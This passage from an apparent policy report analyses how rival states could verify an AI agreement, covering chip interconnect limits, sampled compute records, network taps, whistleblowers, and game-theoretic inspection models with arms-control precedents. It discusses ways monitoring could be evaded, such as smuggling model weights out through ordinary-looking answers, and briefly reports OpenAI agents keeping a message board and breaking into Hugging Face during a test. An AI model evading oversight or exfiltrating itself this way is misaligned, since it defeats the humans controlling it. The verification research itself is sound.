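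B could instead try to make large training runs impossible. Training needs far more communication between chips than answering users does. Scher and Thiergart give the example of dividing chips into groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections can carry text but are too slow for training. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to any software. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports a working prototype, tested with honest and cheating operators. Image and video generation also needed less communication than training, so the limits need not block those services. However, developers keep finding ways to train with less communication, so the limits may have to get stricter over time.

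### Checking declared work

Power readings do not show which model a data centre is training or using. To find that out, B needs A to declare its work and then has to check samples of it. The procedure has five steps:

1. A keeps a record of what each chip ran and when.
2. A gives B a digital fingerprint of each record. This is a short code that does not reveal the data but would no longer match if anyone changed it.
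3. B picks some of the records at random.
4. A sends the original data and software for those records to a small data centre that both states trust. Machines there repeat the computation and compare the results.
5. B adds up the chip-time in all the records and checks that too little is missing for a forbidden run.

Random checks can detect falsification even when few records are false. The chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the share of false records and k is the number of checks. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 checks give a 96 per cent chance of finding a false record if 0.1 per cent of records are false, no matter how many records there are. If A hid a run of 10^25 operations among a year's records from 100,000 chips, the run would take up 0.8 per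 cent of the chip-time. If all records covered equal amounts of chip-time, about 400 checks would give the same 96 per cent chance.

A would therefore do better to leave the run out of the records. To rule this out, B must account for more than 92 per cent of a year's chip-time at a site with 10,000 chips, and more than 99.2 per cent at a site with 100,000. So B has the least room for error when inspecting the largest data centres, even though they are the easiest to find.

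A could create a gap by exaggerating how long its declared work took. If its chips ran at 40 per cent efficiency and it claimed 30 per cent, a quarter of the time it declared would be free for other work. At the site with 10,000 chips, that would be enough for three secret runs a year. Baker and colleagues list estimating a data centre's best possible efficiency among the unsolved research problems.

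Repeating a computation exactly is also hard because small rounding differences can change a model's answers, but this may be getting easier. Cankaya and colleagues report that in April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released software that makes a large model give exactly repeatable results, apparently with little loss of speed.

Finally, B has to be sure that the fingerprints came from the work A's chips really did. The chips themselves could produce the fingerprints. Some leading chips already offer "confidential computing", which runs an agreed program on secret data and lets others confirm that it was the program that ran. Baker and colleagues think that features in the chips could give the clearest view of what the chips are doing. But B would have to trust a chip that A's own industry might have designed. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International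 AI Governance* (Oxford University, 2025) that nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

A separate device avoids some of this difficulty because it can use older and simpler chips that both states can inspect or make together. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that sits beside each AI chip, saves copies of that chip's memory and controls which other chips it can contact. A sealed case would destroy the AI chip if anyone tampered with it.

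Cankaya and colleagues propose network taps on every cable that connects a data centre to the outside. The taps take a fingerprint of all the traffic and erase details that could hide a message, such as the exact timing of the data. Glass splitters divide the light in the cables so that each state can watch what the other's equipment is doing without having to trust a processor the other supplied.

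These taps are meant to stop A from getting a model out of the data centre, though they would not stop A from training one in secret. The design still has a serious gap. In the worst case, A could smuggle a one-terabyte model out of a data centre with 200,000 chips in under three days by hiding it in ordinary-looking answers to users. Making the answers exactly repeatable would close most of this gap. The design also assumes that the taps cover every way out, which guards and inspectors would have to ensure.

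Taps on the connections between chips could reveal secret training directly, but nobody had built the complete device when Cankaya and colleagues described it in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*. They say it is still unclear whether the light would be strong enough after the tap splits it, and whether factories could make enough of the equipment in time. They recommend starting with a pilot that checks only the use of finished models.

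### Whether a safety test took place

B may want proof that A tested a model before deploying it. According to Scher and Thiergart, this is difficult because B has to know that A tested the same model it deployed, neither state can let the other see its secrets, and the test has to measure the right thing.

Confidential computing could help with the first two. Both states would approve the testing software, and the chip would confirm that the software ran on a model with a certain fingerprint. B could then compare that fingerprint with the deployed model's. Lawfare describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which they inspected software together and then ran it on one another's private data. These organisations wanted the demonstration to work, so it is weak evidence of how well the method would work against a hostile government.

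The third and most serious difficulty is that verification can show that the model passed the test, but not that it behaves the same way in real use. For now, B may be able to check whether A followed an agreed procedure, but it would learn much less about whether the model is safe.

### People who know

Large secret projects need staff, any of whom might talk. Three of the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues propose rely on people: programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. States have long experience with all three methods, which can reveal things that leave no physical trace, such as a faked safety test.

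Suppose that each person who knows about a violation has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one person reports it is then 87 per cent if 200 people know, but 18 per cent if only 20 do. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats people's decisions as independent, which they are not. A government that can threaten its engineers' families may silence all of them at once. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective any of the three methods is.

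Staff may know something is wrong long before outsiders do. At OpenAI, one team noticed the agents' message board weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, though a whistleblower could not yet have explained what the board meant.

### How the methods cover one another's gaps

Baker and colleagues think each of their six layers could eventually verify compliance on its own. Three rely on people, and the others are features built into chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. Using several together makes cheating harder because a trick that defeats one often makes another more effective. For example, disguising a training run's pattern of power use takes more chip-time, which is harder to leave out of the records. Moving the run to a secret site avoids the records, but A then has to obtain untracked chips, power and a loyal staff.

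Suppose B has three independent methods, each with a 50 per cent chance of detecting a violation and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. At least one will detect a real violation 87.5 per cent of the time, and at least one will raise a false alarm 14 per cent of the time. In the earlier example, A held back only if the chance of detection exceeded the chance of a false alarm by more than 67 percentage points. One method gives a difference of 45 points, but all three together give 73, which is enough if B always acts on an alarm.

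However, the methods are not fully independent, because power meters, taps and inspectors all fail at a site that A can keep secret. Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden sites to be the first problem to become unmanageable, but they found that existing proposals pay most attention to monitoring known chips and less to finding hidden ones.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper of 23 June, proposes a system that rival states could quickly add to existing data centres. Network taps would record evidence of the work, and random sampling would limit how much of it must be checked. The suggested extra protections are repeating computations on several different trusted machines, accounting for resources, wiping the chips' memory and watching the building. The system is still a design, and one of the paper's stated aims is to find out where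 researchers disagree.

### How long it would take

The sources give very different lead times, partly because some refer to a single device and others to a complete system:

| Method | Estimated readiness |
|---|---|
| Satellite images | In use now |
| Inspectors who count chips | Immediately, if states allow access (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Relatively little preparation (Baker and colleagues) |
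| Demonstration of a network tap | Roughly the cost of a small team of engineers for a few months (Cankaya and colleagues) |
| Devices outside the chip | As little as several months of focused work (Harack and colleagues) |
| Secure processor beside each chip | Less than two years to design and test, then installation (Scher and Thiergart) |
| New features inside chips | Several years before enough new chips are in use (Harack and colleagues) |
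| Verified rules for computing in data centres | A few years of serious effort (Harack and colleagues) |

The estimate of several months for outside devices looks optimistic. That may be enough time to design and build one, but governments would then have to agree on it, make thousands and let experts try to defeat them. The 2026 prototypes show that parts of the system can work, but the published tests of power and current sensors used simulations or at most a few chips.

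Even several months is a long time given how quickly OpenAI recently moved from High to Critical in cybersecurity. Governments that wait for a crisis before starting work on verification will probably have to rely on inspectors, whistleblowers and spies.

David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said that the United States could not verify a Chinese promise to slow down. He was largely right about computing inside data centres, which inspectors currently have little means of verifying. But inspectors could start counting chips as soon as both governments let them in. When methods that take longer to prepare will be ready depends on how much governments spend and how early they begin.

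### How the rule weakens over time

The example so far assumes that A trains its model in one place. Developers prefer this because chips in one building can exchange data quickly, but new methods let them train across scattered sites with ordinary internet connections. Rahman modelled this for sites no larger than 16 H100s, the strictest registration limit in any proposal he examined. He estimates that $31 million of hardware would be enough to reach 10^25 operations within about two years, but that reaching 10^26 would cost $3.8 billion because the method becomes much less efficient as the number of sites grows.

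These estimates are uncertain because Rahman had to extrapolate from the largest published run of this kind, which used about a twentieth of the 10^25 limit. His model also assumes that A has as much good training data as it wants and that the project can run for up to two years, during which whistleblowers and inspectors would have many chances to find it.

A strict treaty could itself give A that much time. Today a developer gains little from a run longer than about four and a half months, because a rival that starts later with better chips and methods will overtake it. In that time, A needs about 2,100 H100s at one site to reach 10^25 operations. If a treaty slowed progress as much as Rahman assumes, the longest useful run would last about two years, and A would need only about 400 H100s.

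The limit also stops covering models of the same ability as training becomes more efficient. Rahman cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10^25 operations today would take about 10^24 in two years, and a site with 1,000 chips could then train it in about a month. To keep covering such models, the two states would have to lower the limit tenfold about every two years. Each reduction would bring in more harmless projects and smaller sites that are harder to find.

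Improvements after the main training run are even harder to detect. A draft treaty that Rahman discusses bans further training of more than 10^23 operations, but 100 H100s can perform that many in about a month. A developer can also improve a finished model's results by letting it compute for longer on each question, and a limit on training does not cover that computation.

Rahman thinks limits on computing power can still be useful. He recommends tracking chips and requiring owners to register sites with large amounts of memory as well as those with high computing speed. Training scattered across many sites is less efficient, so it needs more chips in total, and a good chip registry is more likely to detect it. He considers detecting it through internet traffic much less promising.

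### Training is easier to check than use

A finished model is far easier to hide than the training run that produced it. A one-terabyte model fits in the memory of 13 H100s, which fit in two servers. Anyone with the files can copy them, and B would have to find every copy for as long as the agreement lasts. Training takes long enough to give B some warning, about four weeks at a site with 10,000 chips before a run crosses the 10^25 limit. A can start using the model internally as soon as training ends.

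Large-scale use is easier to check. A public service with millions of users needs thousands of chips, and so would a huge number of AI systems doing research day and night. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to activities that use about this many chips for several months. These include the kind of use most likely to give A a decisive advantage. But a loss of control could begin with a single copy on a few servers, which these methods would miss.

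Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the model inside a closely monitored data centre, so that B has to watch only one place. This requires very strong protection against theft, which conflicts with the MAIM proposal to leave AI projects open to attack. The system described in the June working paper could check that the chips in such a data centre were running only approved models for permitted purposes.

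Harack and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They judged that in 2025 states could not verify rules for computing in data centres, including both training and use, but probably could after five years of serious effort. However, they expect verification of AI in weapons and other mobile devices to remain limited even after five years. Governments guard these devices closely, and the devices do not stay in one place for inspectors to watch.

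Checking which model is running would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. The agents were taking part in a test that OpenAI had meant to run, so its records might have looked proper. A tap on outgoing traffic could have preserved evidence that the agents had reached the internet, but someone would still have had to examine it in time.

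## Inspection when no penalty is credible

Inspections by State B can deter State A from breaking an agreement on AI even if A expects no punishment. The inspectors must be able to find a violation early enough to stop it, so that A loses whatever it hoped to gain.

### The inspection game

An inspection game is a mathematical model of a contest between an inspector with limited resources and someone who might profit from breaking a rule. Game theorists began serious work on such games in the early 1960s, when the American arms-control agency commissioned studies of how to check compliance with treaties. In *Inspection games in arms control*, Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996) describe the ideal result as an inspection scheme that leads the other party to obey.

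*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) gives the example of ticket checks on Munich's public transport. A passenger who cares only about money compares the fare with the fine multiplied by the chance of meeting an inspector. If the fine is 20 times the fare, inspectors need to check one passenger in 20. If passengers caught without tickets had to pay only the ordinary fare, inspectors would have to check everyone.

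In Avenhaus's model of a treaty, a state gets 0 if it complies, gains g if it cheats undetected, and loses b if inspectors detect the cheating. It complies if the chance of detection is above g/(g + b). For a gain of 100 and a penalty of 50, the threshold is 67 per cent. Avenhaus assumes there is always some penalty. Without one, the threshold rises to 100 per cent, and even a 1 per cent chance of escaping detection makes cheating worthwhile.

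In practice, cheating costs something even if nobody punishes it. A may have to buy smuggled chips, build a hidden site and disguise its power use. Let k be the cost of hiding, p the probability that inspectors catch A in time to stop it, and c the probability, in A's eyes, that B would then impose the penalty b. Cheating pays when (1 − p)g − pcb − k is positive. To deter A, the inspectors must therefore catch at least this share of violations:

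(g − k)/(g + cb)

The expected penalty, cb, is 50 if, for example, A sees a 50 per cent chance that B will impose a penalty of 100.

| A's gain (g) | Cost of hiding (k) | Expected penalty (cb) | Share that inspectors must catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 90% |
| 100 | 10 | 50 | 60% |
| 100 | 40 | 0 | 60% |
| 100 | 40 | 50 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 50 | 94% |

In the earlier example of retaliation, A kept its gain of 100 even if B punished it. Here A loses the gain if inspectors catch it, so inspection deters by denial and can work without any penalty. But without a penalty, inspectors must catch 90 per cent of violations when the gain is 100 and the cost of hiding is 10. An expected penalty of 50 lowers this to 60 per cent, and so does raising the cost of hiding to 40. B can raise that cost without making a threat, for example by persuading chip makers to register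 every chip they sell.

The difference between 60 and 90 per cent matters for the technology now in development. In simulations, the power-meter detector caught 87 per cent of disguised training runs, which would be more than enough with an expected penalty of 50 but not quite enough without one.

If A hopes for a decisive advantage, neither a moderate penalty nor a higher hiding cost helps much. If A would gain 1,000, inspectors must catch 99 per cent of violations to deter it with no penalty, and 94 per cent if it expects a penalty of 50.

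### Catching a violation in time

All these figures assume that detection ends the violation. If A can carry on after being detected, it keeps its gain of 100 and, with no penalty to fear, is 90 better off cheating even if inspectors detect every violation. If inspectors detect 95 per cent of violations but A still completes one in ten of those they detect, p is only 85.5 per cent and A expects to gain 4.5 by cheating.

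Something other than B's threats must therefore stop A. Devices that prevent large groups of chips from working together, for example, might do so until A removes them. B could also use the warning to protect itself, perhaps by repairing weaknesses in its networks that A's new system could exploit. A will readily believe that B would do this, because B benefits from it. Such precautions could remove much of A's gain from a system built for cyberattacks. They would help less if the system gave A a decisive advantage, and little if it had already escaped control.

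A might also stop hiding and attempt a breakout, expelling the inspectors and trying to finish before anyone could respond. The run of 10^25 operations in the last section took 29 days on 10,000 chips but three days on 100,000. Limiting the number of chips at each site would therefore give B more time to respond, even if A used all of them for permitted work until the breakout.

*Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) uses the term "critical time" for the longest delay in detection acceptable under an agreement. For nuclear material, inspectors consider how long a state would need to turn it into bomb parts. For a dangerous AI model, the critical time would probably end when a state had a finished copy somewhere the inspectors could not reach.

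Sometimes a violator's gain grows steadily until someone notices, as it might if A secretly used a forbidden model for research. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, show that a state in this position complies only if the expected time to detection is shorter than the penalty divided by the gain per month. In their model, inspectors always find the violation eventually, so a cost of hiding it has the same effect as a penalty of the same size. Suppose A gains 10 a month and hiding the violation costs 10. Without a penalty, inspectors must find the violation within a month on average. If A also faced an expected penalty of 50, they would have six months.

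Avenhaus and Krieger apply their model to European stores of spent nuclear fuel. Inspectors can make surprise visits at the end of each of the first three quarters, and they always carry out a full check at the end of the year. If every visit reveals any violation that has begun, and the inspectors choose their dates well, one surprise visit limits the average time a violation goes undetected to 5.5 months. Two visits reduce this to four months, and three visits reduce it to three months. In the example, one surprise visit would deter A if A expected a penalty of 50, but without a penalty even three would not.

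Large training runs are too short for such a schedule. Inspectors would need 28 visits a year, on independently chosen random dates, to have a 90 per cent chance of arriving during a 29-day run, and 12 for a 60 per cent chance. For a three-day run at a site with 100,000 chips, they would need about 280 visits a year for a 90 per cent chance, so the site would have to be monitored continuously with instruments.

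### Whether the inspectors keep coming

A treaty may allow inspectors a fixed number of visits, which the inspected state can count. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) models a state that sees each visit and can choose when to cheat. If the state faces no penalty and loses nothing by hiding, the paper's formula implies that its expected gain from one violation is proportional to the share of periods without an inspection. If the possible gain is 100, the state can expect 75 with three inspections in twelve months and about 42 with seven.

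If the inspectors commit in advance to a suitable random schedule, the state in this model obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain. Once the inspectors use up their quota, the state is free to cheat. Instruments that record continuously, or visits without a fixed limit, would avoid this problem.

Von Stengel shows that an inspector's best schedule does not depend on how many earlier violations went unnoticed. This is useful because inspectors rarely know what they have missed. The result holds even if the last violation brings by far the largest reward, as it would for a state that stole nuclear material little by little until it had enough for a bomb.

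If A were certain to comply, B's inspections would produce only false alarms, which harm both sides. B would be tempted to stop inspecting, and A would then be tempted to cheat. Avenhaus finds that A therefore cheats occasionally, at random. For example, suppose catching a violation leaves B 80 units better off and a false alarm leaves it 20 units worse off, while inspections detect 95 per cent of violations and raise a false alarm 10 per cent of the time when A complies. By his formula, A then cheats on about 2.6 per cent of occasions, provided that A would comply if inspection were certain.

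Avenhaus's remedy is for the inspector to commit to inspecting and announce in advance how sensitive its tests will be. B's credibility still matters, but a promise to inspect is much easier to believe than a threat to retaliate, because B loses little by keeping it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, makes its promise believable by agreeing with its member states beforehand on the frequency of visits and the budget.

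### The price of openness

To catch more violations, B needs more access, but inspectors may see other things that A wants to hide. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that this tradeoff is the main obstacle to arms control. An agreement has to let B learn enough to trust that A is complying, but not so much that B would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep to the agreement. When even the least intrusive inspections that would satisfy B reveal too much, no agreement is possible.

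In the inspection game, B must ask for access to more of A's secrets when A doubts B's threats. Suppose, using invented numbers, that B can catch 50 per cent of violations with satellites and spies, and each further percentage point requires access that exposes secrets worth 1 to A. If the agreement is worth 30 to A, it will accept inspections that raise the detection rate to at most 80 per cent. Without a credible penalty, B needs a rate of 90 per cent, so the two states cannot agree. With an expected penalty of 50, B needs only 60 per cent, and both states would accept any rate from 60 to 80 per cent.

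If inspections revealed only whether A was complying, an agreement would always be possible in Coe and Vaynman's model, however tempting it was to cheat. A could let B see everything relevant, and B would be no worse off than if they had never agreed. But the model assumes that inspections never raise false alarms and that everyone knows at once when A has succeeded in arming itself. Neither assumption fits well when A uses an AI system only internally.

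Iraq is their most striking case. By 1996 Saddam Hussein had suspended his nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, though he planned to resume them after sanctions ended. Yet Iraq kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and the sites inspectors most wanted to see included his palaces. The office that hid the weapons programmes also protected him. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he still had weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

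A government that refuses inspection may have nothing forbidden to hide. If it kept inspectors out of a data centre that also served its intelligence agencies, other governments would find it hard to tell whether it was protecting those agencies or hiding an illegal training run.

The great powers faced a similar problem between the world wars. They limited battleships without inspections, because a shipyard could hardly conceal a vessel that took years to build. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors, and Britain refused to admit them. The Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen, and France might then have stopped trusting Britain's promise to defend it.

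Governments that do not want an agreement can use fear of spying as an excuse, so their public objections are weak evidence that they actually fear it. The evidence from Iraq is stronger because recordings captured after the invasion show Saddam and his officials privately discussing the danger that inspections posed to the regime.

### Why better monitoring may not help

Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that in AI, improving one part of verification can worsen another. He considers an agreement under which the United States and China must declare every training run above a certain size and have it monitored. If one government fears what the other might learn, it will restrict the data it hands over, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country can then use that doubt to demand a stricter standard of proof. Meeting that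 standard requires more access, which makes the first government even more fearful.

AI could speed up this cycle because it can extract more from the same data. Daley suggests that simple reports of chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable its chips are and how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power. B could also store the reports and analyse them again years later with better systems, so A has to consider what B may be able to infer in the future as well as now.

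Better analysis can also make agreement easier. In the example, suppose it lets B catch 60 per cent of violations without A's help, instead of 50, but each further percentage point gained through access does more harm to A. If that harm rises from 1 to 1.2, A will accept inspections that catch up to 85 per cent instead of 80, which improves the prospects for agreement. If it rises to 1.5, the limit stays at 80, and if it rises to 2, the limit falls to 75. Daley is right that the cycle can happen, but whether it does depends on how much more B learns about A's secrets than about violations. Nobody has measured this for a large AI data centre.

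Daley's main proposal is "filterability", which means that inspection equipment should separate the answer to the agreed question from everything else, and that the inspected state should be able to check what the equipment collected, kept and passed on. A promise by inspectors to ignore what they see would not be enough. He cites research that reduced unnecessary disclosure in six limited verification tasks, but he accepts that nobody has shown it would work against a hostile state.

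Single-purpose devices, which Harack and colleagues propose installing in data centres, would limit what inspectors learn. A device that reports only whether a run has passed an agreed size reveals much less than a copy of the data centre's records. The design in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* would not let confidential data leave the building even in encrypted form, so B could not save it to decrypt later. Inspectors would still have to enter the building to check that the devices were properly installed and connected.

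Managed access could protect A's secrets during such visits. Inspectors enter the site, but the host may cover equipment, switch off screens or lock away documents that have nothing to do with the agreement. A cheat could use this to hide evidence, so the host normally has to prove in some other way that whatever it conceals is innocent. Daley proposes that a joint technical body request managed access when it finds signs of a violation in its records.

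That joint body could also do the inspecting and tell each state only whether the other was complying. Coe and Vaynman think such a third party could in principle remove the trade-off between transparency and security, but only if both states trusted it. The CIA's infiltration of inspection teams in Iraq shows why a state might not trust it.

Daley also wants governments and companies to start jointly testing verification methods before their negotiating positions harden. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He warns that AI would need much shorter cycles.

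Even the best equipment would not make every state want an agreement. Daley assumes that both governments value early warning of each other's progress. A state that expected its lead in AI to become permanent would have little reason to warn its rival, with or without filterability.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismic instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where verification would have required inspectors.

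Daley stresses that neither number came from a scientific calculation. Each reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept. He draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification, which describes a similar argument about testing in large underground cavities. A cavity can muffle an explosion, but nobody knew how easily a cheating state could build one and keep it secret. Opponents of a test ban emphasised the assumptions that made cheating look easiest, while supporters emphasised the difficulties of cheating.

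The inspection game suggests that even seven inspections could have done little by themselves. Suppose instruments record 20 suspicious tremors a year, one of which is a secret test, and inspectors choose at random which to investigate. Three inspections have a 15 per cent chance of finding the test, and seven have a 35 per cent chance. Because the inspectors arrive after the explosion, the cheat keeps what it has learned even if it is caught. If the test gains the cheat 100 and hiding it reduces that gain by 10, the penalty it expects if caught would have to be 600 to deter the test with three inspections, or about 257 with seven. Real inspectors would do better than random choice, but they would still arrive after the explosion.

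A dispute over how many AI data centres to inspect each year could go the same way. Unlike inspectors investigating a nuclear explosion, those who visited a data centre during a training run might still be able to stop the run before it finished.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no standing body of inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a very large weapons programme for years. Governments later tried to add inspections, but Daley reports that the negotiations failed, partly because of disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls.

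Daley also thinks the technology made these disputes harder to settle. He draws on Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023), which studies how technology with both civilian and military uses complicates cooperation between states. In his summary, it matters how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses and how deeply the technology is embedded in ordinary industry. A missile silo is conspicuous and has no civilian purpose. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and it may stand in a factory full of valuable commercial secrets.

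AI data centres are as hard to conceal as a missile silo, but what happens inside may be as hard to classify as the contents of a fermenter. The same chips can serve a hospital, a search engine and an army in a single day. Counting chips therefore exposes fewer secrets than checking what a model is doing. The Soviet case shows that a state may cheat on a large scale when it expects neither inspectors nor punishment, though it does not show that inspections would have stopped the weapons programme.

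### Narrower inspections for missiles

The most encouraging precedent is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their intermediate-range land-based missiles. Satellites could not reliably find these missiles because they travelled on mobile launchers. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded "anytime anywhere" inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American policymakers eventually realised that they could not accept such inspections either, because Soviet inspectors would have been able to study American stealth technology, radar and industrial methods.

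In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States proposed access to only one production site. It also developed a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. American officials knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. Soviet leaders decided that their generals opposed inspections mainly to cover up waste and incompetence. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the treaty became possible because both sides now thought inspections would expose few important secrets.

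The INF sensor achieved filterability in Daley's sense, and it did not set off the cycle he describes. But inspectors needed it only to identify the type of a large physical object. An inspector of AI deployments might have to find out which model thousands of chips were running and for what purpose, without learning how the model worked. INF is therefore a better precedent for a simple rule, such as a limit on the number of chips at a site, than for a rule about the safety of a particular model.

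The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, as the two governments had agreed. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied. The United States left the treaty in 2019. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research organisation sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to preserve the agreement. If Beijing shares this view, it will expect little punishment even for a violation that inspectors have proved.

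### Inspections that nobody requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives its members a stronger right of inspection than the INF Treaty did. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site on another member's territory at short notice. The accused state cannot refuse, though it may limit what inspectors see to protect unrelated secrets. No member has ever requested one, even though several have accused others of breaking the treaty. When Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent to poison a former spy in Salisbury in 2018, it asked the treaty's inspectors to analyse samples in Britain, not to search sites in Russia.

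Governments may hold back from requesting an inspection for several reasons. A request is a public accusation, and it may reveal what the accuser's spies know. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the accused state has moved the evidence, the failed search embarrasses the accuser and makes the accused look innocent. The accused may also demand inspections in return. If the accuser expects no penalty even after a successful search, it has little reason to take these risks.

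An unused right of inspection deters very little. If inspectors would find 90 per cent of violations when called in, but A thinks B would call them in only 10 per cent of the time, then p, the chance of detection A expects, is 9 per cent.

The convention's routine inspections, by contrast, have taken place thousands of times. They cover sites that members have declared, and nobody has to make an accusation first. An AI agreement could likewise make inspections of registered data centres routine. Inspecting a suspected secret site would still require an accusation, which the joint technical body would make under Daley's proposal. That body would be harmed less than a rival government by a search that found nothing, but two suspicious governments would first have to agree on who ran the body.

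## Reciprocity, penalties and assurances after detection

Proof that State A has broken an agreement changes nothing until State B acts on it. In January 1961, when the disarmament debate was mostly about how to catch violators, the American strategist Fred Iklé asked what should happen after they were caught, in a Foreign Affairs article titled *After Detection* (Iklé, 1961). "Detecting violations is not enough," he wrote, because only the political and military consequences decide whether the violator gains in the end (quoted in The Foreign Service Journal, 2009). Forty years later, in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, Roberts (2001) still called Iklé's question the fundamental one about compliance with arms control.

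*The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960), published a year before the article, lists four things a violator might fear. World opinion may turn against it. The injured country may react politically. It may also take military steps to get back to where it would have been without the agreement, or go further and make the violator worse off than if there had been no agreement.

World opinion will hardly worry a government that expects a decisive advantage. A has good reason to doubt that B would retaliate by going further than restoration. Restoration is easier to believe, because in AI it means only that B resumes the training or deployment it had given up. Disliking being the only state still holding back is reason enough for B to do this, even if it has no wish to hurt A.

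### When mutual restraint can last

Suppose A and B decide every month whether to hold back or race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff for that month, and the second is B's.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so in a single month both race and get 1. But if the months go on indefinitely, B can adopt the rule of holding back as long as A does and racing for ever once A has raced. A has reason to believe B would follow through, because once A is racing, B gets 1 by racing too and 0 by holding back. In the earlier example, by contrast, retaliating left B a further 60 worse off.

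Let δ be the weight a government gives to next month's payoff compared with this month's. It lies between 0 and 1, and it is low if leaders are impatient or think the contest may soon be over. If A always holds back, its total is 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). If it races, it gets 5 this month and 1 in every later month, a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good when

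3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. A gains 2 this month by cheating and loses 2 in every later month, so it has no reason to cheat if the later months together matter to it at least as much as this one.

This assumes that B can always respond. Suppose instead that A's violation has a probability h of being a successful breakout, after which A gets 5 every month for ever and nothing B does makes any difference. If the breakout fails, B races and A gets 1 a month as before. A's expected payoff in each later month is then 5h + (1 − h), or 1 + 4h, and the condition becomes

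3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ(1 + 4h)/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ(1 − h) ≥ 0.5.

If h is above one half, no value of δ satisfies this condition. Reciprocity works because B can make A's future worse, and B loses that ability if A's breakout succeeds. Patience normally helps cooperation, but it then makes cheating more tempting, because a government that cares about the distant future gains more from winning permanently.

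B doesn't have to race for ever after a violation. It could race for a fixed number of months and then return to restraint, which would limit the damage if it had acted on a false alarm. How long it must race depends heavily on h:

| Chance that a violation wins the race (h) | Smallest δ at which restraint can last | Months B must race to deter A if δ is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 3 |
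| 0.2 | 0.63 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 9 |
| 0.4 | 0.83 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | No length is enough |

B can be forgiving when one violation is unlikely to decide who wins the race. If a violation might well decide it, B has to threaten a long race, and a mistaken accusation would set off that same long race.

Slow detection weakens deterrence. If A can cheat for n months before B notices, the condition becomes δⁿ(1 − h) ≥ 0.5. With δ at 0.9 and no chance of a breakout (h = 0), B has six months to discover the violation. If h is 0.2, B has four months. In practice, h would also rise the longer A went undetected.

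The United States and China struck a truce in their tariff dispute in October 2025 and have since extended it to 10 January 2027. The truce is close to the version of the game without a breakout, because each government can restore its tariffs if the other does, and no single tariff will decide the trade war. An AI agreement would be closer to that version if it kept h low, for example by limiting the number of chips at each site so that no violation could get far in a month. B could also keep engineers and chips ready to resume work at once, but this would also help B break out, and A would notice.

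Even when the condition holds, restraint is not guaranteed, because it is also stable for both states to race from the start. The game also assumes that B prefers racing alongside A to holding back alone, which may not be true if B fears losing control of AI. If a second reckless project would add a great deal to the danger, B might prefer to hold back even after A has cheated, as states do in the model by Roussel and colleagues when a catastrophe would be bad enough. B's threat to race would then not be believable, and A could cheat without expecting B to follow.

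### The American response to Russia's missile

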